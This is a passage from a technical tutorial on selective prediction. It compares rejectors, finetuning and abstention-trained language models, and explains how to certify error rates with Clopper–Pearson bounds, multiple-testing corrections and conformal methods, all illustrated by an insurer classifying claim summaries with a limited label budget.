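|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.1 | 72.9 |
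| SQuAD-Adv | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 64.2 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |

A rejector trained on TriviaQA helped on HotpotQA, and vice versa. Nothing transferred to or from SQuAD-Adv, whose adversarial examples are artificial and specific. But the rejector lost at most 4.3 points, while finetuning lost up to 14.3. A bad rejector only reorders the predictions, whereas finetuning on the wrong data can also make the predictions themselves worse.

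If the insurer had labels only for summaries from a different broker, it would do better to leave the classifier unchanged and train a rejector. It would still need some labels from the new broker to check that the rejector beats MaxProb there.

### Training a language model to abstain

A language model can learn rejection through *abstention training*, which finetunes it to answer "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong. This changes the model's other answers as well as when it abstains, so a lower error rate can come from better answers or from abstaining.

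Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. If a model answers a share c of the questions, its selective risk is:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong.

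They applied this to TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a threshold on the original model's *semantic entropy*, which is computed by sampling ten more answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely they are spread over the groups. The table works out the formula for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with both methods abstaining on 273.

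| | Threshold on the original model | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before abstaining | 398 | 398 |
| Errors removed by abstaining | 237 | 235 |
| Errors removed by better answers | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 (22.1%) | 118 (16.2%) |

TruthRL's whole advantage came from answering better. Across three models and three datasets, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions the original model would have got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. When the threshold used a weaker confidence score, the average log-probability of the answer, its figure was only 59.5%. With only this baseline for comparison, TruthRL would have seemed much better at deciding when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues note that Feng et al. (2023) saw the same pattern in ordinary classifiers that learn to reject during training.

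They therefore propose training the model only for accuracy, then fitting a separate rejector. With a probe as the rejector, selective risk was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's at the same coverage. This lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models the method's selective risk was 0.3 points higher on average. The method's clearer advantage is that the user can change coverage at any time by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

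Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence scores, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B, but a probe fitted after the training still worked well. An insurer that finetunes its classifier should also retrain its rejector, because the old one was fitted to the previous model's errors. The training used 5,000 or 10,000 questions per dataset, and the test questions came from the same dataset, so the results do not cover small samples or distribution shift.

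Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used less data. They gave Qwen3-14B a score of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above τ, which is Chow's rule with c = 1 − τ. They compared reinforcement learning on this score with a rejector for the frozen model. The rejector was a LoRA update that learned to judge whether an answer was correct.

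The results below are for τ = 0.65 and 0.85 together. The baseline prompts the original model to assess whether its answer is true, then calibrates the resulting probability.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's own judgment | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
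| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Trained rejector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

The rejector's gain on TriviaQA did not come from better calibration alone. Fitting a logistic regression to the original model's judgments with the same training labels left the score at 0.0241. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because the rejector learned from 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning from only 504. The differences between the reinforcement-learning versions varied too much to show that any of the changes helped.

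On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the rejector trained and calibrated on TriviaQA scored below always abstaining. Marking errors may explain part of this result. A person reviewed 150 responses from both datasets with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct answers that the automatic check had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed cases brought the rejector's score on NQ-Open to −0.0040, too close to zero to show whether answering was worthwhile.

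The two studies disagree about how much reinforcement learning helps, possibly because they used different amounts of training data. A model trained to abstain did not clearly outperform a good separate rejector in either study. If the calibration set is small and the classifier's accuracy is too low, these results favour using most of the labels to improve the classifier and keeping the rest for a simple rejector or threshold.

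### Choosing with a given set of labels

In the table below, base accuracy is "sufficient" if the ceiling on coverage, a/(1 − r), is well above the coverage the user needs, since real rejectors fall short of that ceiling. A task is "easy" if a few hundred examples are enough to teach it to a generic pretrained model, as with QNLI, and "hard" if they are not, as with finding answers in passages.

With a 5% risk limit, a perfect rejector could accept at most 84% of the insurer's summaries. If the insurer needs to accept 80%, that margin is too small for an imperfect rejector, so it should finetune the classifier if it has the weights and train a new one if it does not. If accepting 50% is enough, a rejector may be sufficient.

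| Access to weights | Base accuracy | Task | Origin of the labels | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too low | Hard | Target | Finetune, then set a threshold |
| Yes | Sufficient | Hard | Target | Compare finetuning with a rejector, since either may win |
| Yes | Well above chance | Easy | Target | Finetune, and use a simple new classifier as a check |
| Yes or no | Near chance | Easy | Target | Train a new classifier |
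| No | Sufficient | Easy or hard | Target | Train a rejector, and on an easy task compare it with a new classifier |
| No | Too low | Easy | Target | Train a new classifier, perhaps with the base classifier's probabilities as features |
| No | Too low | Hard | Target | Accept lower coverage with a rejector, or collect many more labels |
| Yes or no | Sufficient | Easy or hard | A similar new setting | Train a rejector and check it on a few target labels |
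| Yes or no | Too low | Easy or hard | Another new setting | Collect target labels before changing the classifier |

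## Setting the threshold and certifying the error rate

A rejector, a finetuned classifier and a new classifier all give each prediction a confidence score, and the insurer must decide which scores are high enough to accept. Suppose a threshold of 0.85 accepts 100 of the 150 summaries held back from training, with 4 errors. The observed selective risk is 4%, but this doesn't establish that the true selective risk is within a 5% limit. If the true risk were 8%, a sample of 100 accepted summaries would still contain 4 or fewer errors about 9% of the time. The insurer may also have tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best, which favours thresholds that did better on these 150 summaries than they will on later ones.

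### The Clopper–Pearson bound

When the threshold is fixed in advance, each calibration example is either rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that if the threshold accepts n examples, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution with n trials and an error probability equal to the true selective risk.

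The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*, which dates from 1934, is the error rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would have only a small probability δ. For k errors among n accepted examples, it is the u that solves:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n−i) = δ

The bound falls below the true selective risk in at most a share δ of calibration samples, so its confidence level is 1 − δ. For the insurer's 4 errors in 100:

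| True selective risk | Chance of 4 errors or fewer in 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 44% |
| 7.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.4% |

The bound at 90% confidence is therefore about 7.8%, so the insurer can certify a 10% limit but not a 5% one. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) gives an equivalent form that a spreadsheet can compute: u is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative that works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a looser bound of 14.7% on the same data.

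With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)^n = δ. At 90% confidence, certifying an error rate of at most 10%, 5% or 1% takes 22, 45 or 230 accepted examples, respectively. One error raises the number needed for the 5% limit from 45 to 77. Rejected examples do not count towards these totals.

The 90% describes the procedure and is not the probability that an issued certificate is correct. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the true selective risk is 40% and the limit is 20%. If 20 accepted examples contain no errors, the upper bound on the risk is 13.9% at 95% confidence, which is below the limit, so the procedure issues a certificate. This happens in only about one in 27,000 samples, well within the procedure's 5% allowance, but every certificate issued is false. If the insurer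 tests many poor rejectors and one obtains a certificate, the insurer should not be 95% sure that this rejector's risk is within the limit.

### Two corrections for trying many thresholds

The bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. Testing several thresholds gives each unsafe one its own chance of passing. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false certificate from K independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^K, which is 88% for 20 tests at δ = 0.1. Neighbouring thresholds accept many of the same examples, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

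Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each one, compute a p-value: the probability of so few errors among its accepted examples if its selective risk were exactly at the limit.
3. Apply a testing rule that has at most a probability δ of certifying any unsafe threshold.
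4. Use the certified threshold that accepts the most inputs.

The *Bonferroni correction*, the simplest rule for step 3, certifies a threshold if its p-value is at most δ/K. The chance of any false certificate is then at most δ, even if the tests are dependent. But with 20 thresholds, the insurer would need 104 error-free summaries instead of 45 to certify a 5% limit, and the bound for 4 errors in 100 would rise from 7.8% to 12.1%.

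*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this problem. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from the strictest to the most lenient. Each test uses the full δ, and testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ regardless of the number of thresholds.

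The table applies both rules to the insurer's 150 summaries, with a 10% limit and 90% confidence.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Clopper–Pearson bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 15 | 0 | 14.2% | 0.206 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 9.4% | 0.080 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 4 | 7.8% | 0.024 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 8 | 10.6% | 0.141 |

Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.1/4 = 0.025, so it certifies the threshold of 0.85. Fixed-sequence testing certifies nothing because it fails at its first step, where 15 examples are too few to certify a 10% limit even with no errors. If it had started at 0.95, it would have passed there and at 0.85, failed at 0.75, and so certified 0.85, with 67% coverage.

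### Fixed sequences that stop too early

This failure is common in practice. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care, using a grid of 59 thresholds. Testing upwards from the smallest threshold would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs, although Bonferroni found certifiable thresholds in 17 of the 18. An earlier version of the system used fixed-sequence testing and certified none of the 45 combinations tried.

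Basu had much better results on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants, where fixed-sequence testing raised certified coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%. But the 10% limit there applied to accepted errors as a share of all requests. Every calibration example counts towards that estimate, so it uses as much data at strict thresholds as at loose ones. The limit is also weaker than a 10% limit on selective risk, since at the insurer's 67% coverage it would allow a selective risk of 15%.

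The simplest remedy is to start the sequence later. The insurer can use its plentiful unlabelled summaries to estimate how many calibration examples each threshold will accept, then start at one likely to accept about 40. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of their 5,000 calibration images. They also propose starting at several points and dividing δ among them. *I-CALM* (2026) uses several starting points with language models, for cases where the strictest thresholds accept too few answers.

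Another remedy is to choose one threshold on separate data and test only that one. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with Bonferroni. Their system accepts an answer to a mathematics problem when machine-checked proofs support enough of a model's sampled solutions. They had 125 combinations of thresholds, 151 calibration problems and a 15% risk limit. Bonferroni certified no combination in any of 20 random splits of the data, while choosing one combination on separate problems and testing only that one gave a certificate in 12 of them.

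The sample size explains much of the difference. The system accepted about 21% of the 151 problems, or about 32. Bonferroni tests each combination at δ = 0.0004, and at that level even 48 accepted answers with no errors are too few, whereas 19 would be enough for a single test at δ = 0.05. When a better translation model let the system find proofs for more problems, Bonferroni succeeded in 17 of 20 splits.

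In the PriceCheck study, *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), the Bonferroni correction produced no certificates in 300 trial calibrations. Testing in two orders fixed in advance produced certificates in 23 and 22 of them, so a good order helps but cannot make up for a sample that is much too small.

### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* also uses a calibration set to give a guarantee, but the guarantee is about sets of classes. A simple version works as follows:

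1. For each of the 150 calibration summaries, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
2. Sort these scores. For a 90% guarantee, take the one in position 0.9 × 151, rounded up, which is the 136th smallest.
3. For a new summary, return every class whose score is no higher than this cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%, perhaps "home" and "travel". On average over calibration samples and new inputs, the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time. Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the correct class, which is different from the share of inputs accepted.

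It is tempting to accept a prediction whenever the set has only one class, but the guarantee does not limit the error rate of those predictions. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give two outcomes for a two-class task that both satisfy a 90% guarantee:

| Sets with one class, correct | Sets with one class, wrong | Sets with both classes | Selective risk if only one-class sets count as accepted |
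|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

In the second case, every accepted prediction is wrong, though real classifiers are rarely that bad. On the skin-lesion images that Mehrtens and colleagues tested, one-class sets were right more often than the guarantee required. But that extra accuracy came from the classifier's confidence score, and the insurer could threshold that score directly and certify the error rate with Clopper–Pearson.

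*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in engineering design, where a program selects the cheapest design that a model predicts to be safe. A conformal safety margin that covered about 90% of random designs covered as few as 17% of the selected ones. Conformal risk control extends the method from coverage to other losses, but *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes it as a bound on an expected loss. Because that expectation is an average over all inputs, bounding it does not limit the error rate among the accepted ones.

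### What every certificate assumes

Clopper–Pearson certificates and conformal sets both assume that the calibration examples represent future inputs, which is why the error rate at the MaxProb thresholds in *SHIFT-JEV* could exceed its limit on shifted data. Mehrtens and colleagues found that conformal sets missed their coverage target on tissue images from new hospitals, and again when they changed only the class frequencies. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

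The binomial calculation also requires independent examples. The PriceCheck study had 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By a standard approximation, 100 of these answers carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 3.74 × 0.45) ≈ 37 independent ones. The insurer would have the same issue if its calibration set contained ten summaries about a single storm.

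If the insurer only needs to clear a fixed backlog, it can certify a threshold for that backlog by labeling a random sample of its summaries, without assumptions about the distribution. The guarantee relies only on the random draw, so it holds however the backlog differs from the training data, but it doesn't cover next month's summaries. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a system that decides which power-grid failures to simulate.

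### Reweighting source examples

Under covariate shift, the insurer could instead reweight its labelled letters to resemble summaries. The weight of an input x is the density ratio:

w(x) = frequency of x in the target / frequency of x in the source

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this correction for conformal sets. The selective risk estimate becomes the total weight of accepted errors divided by the total weight of accepted examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift, with weights that are ratios of class frequencies.

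Suppose that 5% of letters and 50% of summaries use abbreviations, and that letters and summaries are otherwise alike. An abbreviated letter gets a weight of 50/5 = 10 and a plain one gets 50/95 = 0.53. A few letters then dominate the estimate. A common rule of thumb, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also uses, measures the loss by the *effective sample size*:

effective n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

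For 1,000 letters this is 1,000² / 5,263 = 190. The weighted errors are not binomial, so the insurer cannot put 190 into the Clopper–Pearson formula. It can instead keep each letter with probability w/10. That leaves the 50 abbreviated letters and about 50 plain ones, which are a sample from the target distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to them.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (September 2026) compares this kind of sampling with weighted conformal sets and a weighted form of Learn-then-Test. In one example, the density ratio is 21 in a tiny region and about 0.99 elsewhere. The effective sample size falls by less than a quarter, but any bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively divides the calibration set's size by 21.

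In practice, the insurer does not know the density ratio. It could train a classifier to distinguish letters from summaries and convert the classifier's odds into weights, but errors in the weights would make the certificate unreliable. If some abbreviations never occur in letters, reweighting the letters cannot account for them.

### Methods that use unlabelled target data

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends weighting to the risk of selected predictions. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) also require a guarantee of minimum coverage on the target, because a method can otherwise satisfy the limit on selective risk by rejecting almost everything. They use labelled source examples to establish the risk and unlabelled target inputs to establish the coverage. Halving the gap between the guaranteed coverage and the highest achievable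 coverage roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

They also prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid method can reliably certify every achievable case, at any sample size. Their practical method therefore assumes that inputs fall into groups fixed in advance, and that the shift changes only how common each group is.

The method issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with the true weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version violated its guarantees. Thresholds based on estimates with no margin for uncertainty violated them significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tried to certify a SQuAD question-answering system for NewsQA, the method issued no certificate. A later check suggested that the required coverage was unattainable at the chosen risk limit.

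*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) learns weights for the source examples without estimating a density ratio. The insurer doesn't know the correct class of an unlabelled summary, but it can compute the conformal scores of all four classes, and the correct class's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This gives limits on the score distribution for the target. The method then chooses the weights that minimise a bound on the average error in the conformal guarantee across all guarantee levels, so the bound only weakly limits the error at the 90% level.

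Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, treat the classifier's predictions on target inputs as labels. This overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the predicted class always has the best score. They therefore replace uncertain predictions with random classes, which raises the cut-off and enlarges the sets. The table shows how often sets intended to contain the correct class 80% of the time did so on distorted images.

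| Images and distortion | Source labels | Predictions as labels | Predictions, random where uncertain | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| Digits, strong | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |

The randomised version overshot the intended share under milder distortion and fell far short of it on strongly distorted digits. Its theorem allows for the shortfall, because the guaranteed share falls as the classifier's loss on the target data rises. The share stayed near 80% at every level of distortion only when the method used true target labels. Like Correia and Louizos's method, this one concerns conformal sets, so it would not certify the insurer's selective risk even if it achieved the intended share.

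### When the right answers change

None of these methods protects against an arbitrary conditional shift, such as responsibility for burst pipes moving to another department. The summaries have the same distribution before and after the move, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and reweighting has no effect.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of change with a change in frequencies, using classifiers for the CLINC150 requests and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions. When requests outside the known intents rose to 30% of traffic, accuracy under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true frequencies raised accuracy to 93.5%, at 45.5% coverage. Estimated weights kept coverage at 68.7% but gave only 86.7% accuracy, below the target.

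They then turned some confident correct predictions into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. At a severity of 5%, calibrating on new labels restored accuracy to 91.3% but reduced coverage to 51.7%. At 10%, no run obtained a certificate. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a change of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### Whether the data can return a certificate at all

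The main subject of the study, published in September 2026, is how often a calibration set can produce a certificate when the threshold really is safe. Priye and colleagues call this *availability* and calculate it in two steps. First, find the largest number of errors e* that would still pass the Clopper–Pearson test. Then:

availability = probability of e* errors or fewer among n accepted examples, at the true selective risk

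For the insurer's 100 accepted summaries, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, e* is 5. If the true selective risk is 5%, the threshold has a 62% chance of being certified. If it is 8%, the chance is only 18%, even though the risk is still below the limit.

When the true risk is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying at 95% confidence that it is below a 10% limit requires 179 accepted examples. If certificates for 50 groups must all hold together, each group needs 450. The gap between the true risk and the limit matters much more than the number of groups. With 50 groups and a true risk of 9%, each group would need 13,407. Using labels to improve the classifier can therefore make a certificate easier to obtain than using them to enlarge the calibration set.

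The insurer might want a separate certificate for each of its four departments. If the 100 accepted summaries divide evenly, each department has 25. With a Bonferroni correction, each test has a δ of 0.025. Certifying a 10% limit at that level requires 36 summaries without an error, so no department could be certified, even with perfect predictions.

Priye and colleagues measured how much coverage they could certify on four tasks, with a single certificate and then with one for each group. The groups were tool-call types, comment categories, lesion types and film genres.

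| Task | Accuracy | Groups | 80% target, single certificate | 80% target, every group | 90% target, single certificate | 90% target, every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 4 | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 5 | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesions | 86% | 7 | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendations | 76% | 18 | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

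Dividing the data can help, because each group gets its own threshold. With an 80% target, dividing the data into two groups of film genres raised certified coverage from 65% to 79%. As the groups became smaller, the shortage of examples outweighed this benefit.

Merging groups can produce more certificates. In simulations, a planner given every group's true error rate and traffic certified 15.7 percentage points more coverage than merging groups into units of similar size. A planner that estimated these quantities from available labels gained only 0.5 points. Generating several groupings on one half of the planning data and choosing among them on the other half gained 6.0 points on average, but almost nothing in the median case. When the confidence score did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, no grouping method helped.

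Giving a larger share of δ to groups close to certification gained another 3.8 points with true error rates and 1.1 with estimated ones. The certificates remain valid as long as the user fixes the shares before seeing the calibration labels and the shares sum to at most δ.

Merged groups may also be useless to the people who rely on the certificates. The insurer could obtain a joint certificate for travel and health claims, but the health department could still receive far more errors than the limit allows. On a dataset of requests to a home assistant, forbidding merges between unrelated topics reduced coverage by 17 to 25 points.

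## How many labels are needed and how to divide them

The insurer may have to use its 500 labelled summaries to train a model, choose between models and thresholds, and certify the result. A few hundred labels are often enough to improve a classifier or a rejector noticeably, but certifying an error rate of 1% or 2% can take thousands.

### Labels for training a rejector

Ye and Durrett trained rejectors for an unchanged SQuAD model on 100, 300 and 500 questions from each target dataset. The figures are areas under the coverage-F1 curve, so higher is better.

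| Confidence score | Labels | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Rejector with probabilities and lengths | 100 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| | 300 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| | 500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus word types | 100 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| | 300 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| | 500 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 100 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
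| | 300 | 82.7 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| | 500 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

With 100 labels, both simpler rejectors did worse than MaxProb on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The rejector with LIME attributions beat MaxProb on all three datasets, and with 300 labels it achieved 75% to 91% of the gain it reached with 500.

These numbers are too optimistic for the insurer, because a rejector learns mostly from errors. The SQuAD model got 47% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so 100 labeled questions included about 47 errors. The insurer's classifier gets 20% of summaries wrong, so it would take about 235 labeled summaries to include as many. By this rough measure, the insurer's 350 training summaries contain about as many errors as 150 TriviaQA questions, and with that many questions the simpler rejectors still performed close to MaxProb.

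Adding features can hurt when labels are scarce. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC with 100 labels, a rejector that used only the model's class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.737, and one that also used word types had 0.694. With 500 labels, the rejector with word types did better, with 0.793 compared to 0.779. The rejector with LIME attributions had the most features but still did best at 100 labels, with 0.761, so a few informative features can more than make up for many weak ones.

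A language model trained to grade answers needs more labels than a random forest, though far fewer than you might expect from its number of trainable weights. Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded answers for their LoRA rejectors from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. They also set aside 2,000 answers for temperature scaling. The insurer's 350 labels are near the bottom of the range they tested for training.

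Kamath and colleagues varied the number of questions from an outside dataset. At every number they tested, using the questions to train a rejector worked better than using them to train BERT further, even though a fifth of them were used to choose the rejector's settings. Training BERT further works better when the questions come from the test dataset itself.

### Labels for finetuning

Chen and colleagues tested ASPEST, which finetunes five copies of a classifier on hard examples, with several label budgets. The table shows areas under the accuracy-coverage curve. The simpler method also finetunes five copies and labels the inputs with the smallest margins.

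| Method | Digits, 100 labels | Digits, 500 labels | DomainNet, 500 labels | DomainNet, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, smallest margin | 78.6% | 94.3% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| ASPEST | 88.8% | 96.6% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

The number of classes explains much of the difference between the datasets. The digits have ten classes, so 500 labels average 50 per class. DomainNet has 345 classes, so 500 labels average fewer than two per class, and doubling them added only about two points. The insurer's 350 training labels average nearly 90 per class, but a rare type of claim will have far fewer.

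A better method can reduce the number of labels needed. On DomainNet, ASPEST with 500 labels did about as well as the simpler method with 1,000. On the digits, its lead shrank from ten points to two as the number of labels increased, and its accuracy rose from about 72% with 100 labels to 89% with 1,000.

Extra components can also reduce performance when labels are few. Chen and colleagues added unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target inputs to make a model's features work on both distributions. With 500 labels on the digits, one version raised the area from 96.6% to 97.0%, but with 100 labels, domain adaptation lowered it by more than 4%. They also tuned ASPEST's main settings on a different DomainNet shift and kept them fixed, so tuning used no labels from the other datasets. The insurer can likewise save labels by starting from published settings.

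The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to the number of labels needed, except for very small corrections. Cattelan and Silva needed fewer than 100 images on CIFAR-100 to fit the single number in their p-norm score. For larger models, the number of labels needed depends more on how much the pretrained model has already learned about the task. The insurer can check whether more labels would help by training on 75, 150 and 300 summaries and seeing whether the results on held-out summaries are still improving.

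Correcting the probabilities may not require labels. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a weaker but better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model gives an event a probability of 10% on half the inputs and 70% on the other half, an average of 40%, while the weaker model is calibrated and always gives 50%. The smallest correction that makes the averages equal raises the stronger model's probabilities to 20% and 80%. On common benchmarks, the method reduced the expected calibration error of language models with 8 billion parameters by over 40%. But the weaker model must be calibrated on the target, or at least better calibrated there than the stronger one, and the insurer would need some labelled summaries to check that.

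### Labels for choosing between models

Comparing two models on the same examples takes far fewer labels than estimating each model's error rate separately, because examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference between their error rates.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured the saving from paired comparisons on language models that solve mathematics problems by sampling several answers and taking a vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, a paired comparison needed 935 problems on one benchmark and 397 on another to show that nine votes were better than a single answer, while separate bounds would have needed about 21,300 and 9,400. For GPT-4.1 mini, even paired comparisons left small gaps of 1.7 and 2.6 percentage points unresolved after 1,319 and 500 problems.

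Suppose the insurer compares its old classifier with a finetuned one on 100 summaries. Only the finetuned classifier is right on 9 of them, and only the old one is right on 3, so the finetuned classifier is six percentage points more accurate on this sample. But if the two were equally good, the finetuned one would still be right on at least 9 of those 12 summaries about 7% of the time by chance.

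Choosing between rejectors is harder. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies how many labels must be read to find which candidate would win if every example in a fixed pool were labeled. When candidates are compared by accuracy, examples on which they predict the same class cannot affect the result. But two rejectors for the same classifier always predict the same class and differ only in the order in which they accept examples. Suppose rejector A accepts summary 1 before summary 2, and rejector B does the reverse. If only one of the summaries is misclassified, the better rejector is the one that accepts it later, so the insurer has to label summaries even when the predictions agree.

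Kuboyama ranks the candidates by a variant of the area under the risk-coverage curve. It divides the accepted errors by all inputs, including rejected ones, which gives an error at position r among n examples (counting from 0) this weight:

(n − r − 1/2) / n²

When this area is computed from 100 examples, an error on the first accepted prediction counts 199 times as much as an error on the last. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the examples on which the candidates disagreed settled every choice based on accuracy but none based on the area. Choosing by area took 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even when the most useful labels were picked in hindsight. When Kuboyama compared confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers, finding the one with the best area took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any candidate within 0.0005 of the best area reduced this to between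 50% and 67%.

These shares are high because the method must identify the winner on that pool with certainty. A random sample can identify a winner with far fewer labels, at some risk of being wrong.

### Labels for a certificate

The number of labels needed for a certificate rises steeply as the error rate falls. Li and Long calculate how many labeled examples an upper bound needs to be at most twice the true risk, at 95% confidence, assuming the observed error rate equals the true one. Their bound holds for whichever of 24 candidates the user picks. The last row is the product of the first two.

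| True risk | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 9,546 | 4,388 | 1,507 | 626 | 223 |
| Expected errors among them | 95 | 88 | 75 | 63 | 45 |

The number of errors varies much less than the number of examples, because errors supply most of the information about a low error rate. Reducing the candidates from 24 to 4 lowers the number of examples required only slightly, to 8,917 at 1% risk and 201 at 20%. A rejector would need this many accepted examples.

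The bound is loose mostly because it lets the user check the results at any time and stop whenever the bound is good enough. GPT-4.1 mini made 26 errors on 659 problems, which gave a bound of 10.9%. A similar bound for a sample size fixed in advance would have been 6.6%. The insurer knows how many labels it has, so it can fix the sample size and use the tighter bound. Priye and colleagues' figure of 179 accepted examples, for a true risk of 5% and a limit of 10%, was also for a fixed sample size.

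Stopping early is useful when labelling is slow or expensive. An auditor who needed a bound of 15% could have stopped after 153 problems with GPT-4.1 mini and after 493 with Qwen2.5-7B.

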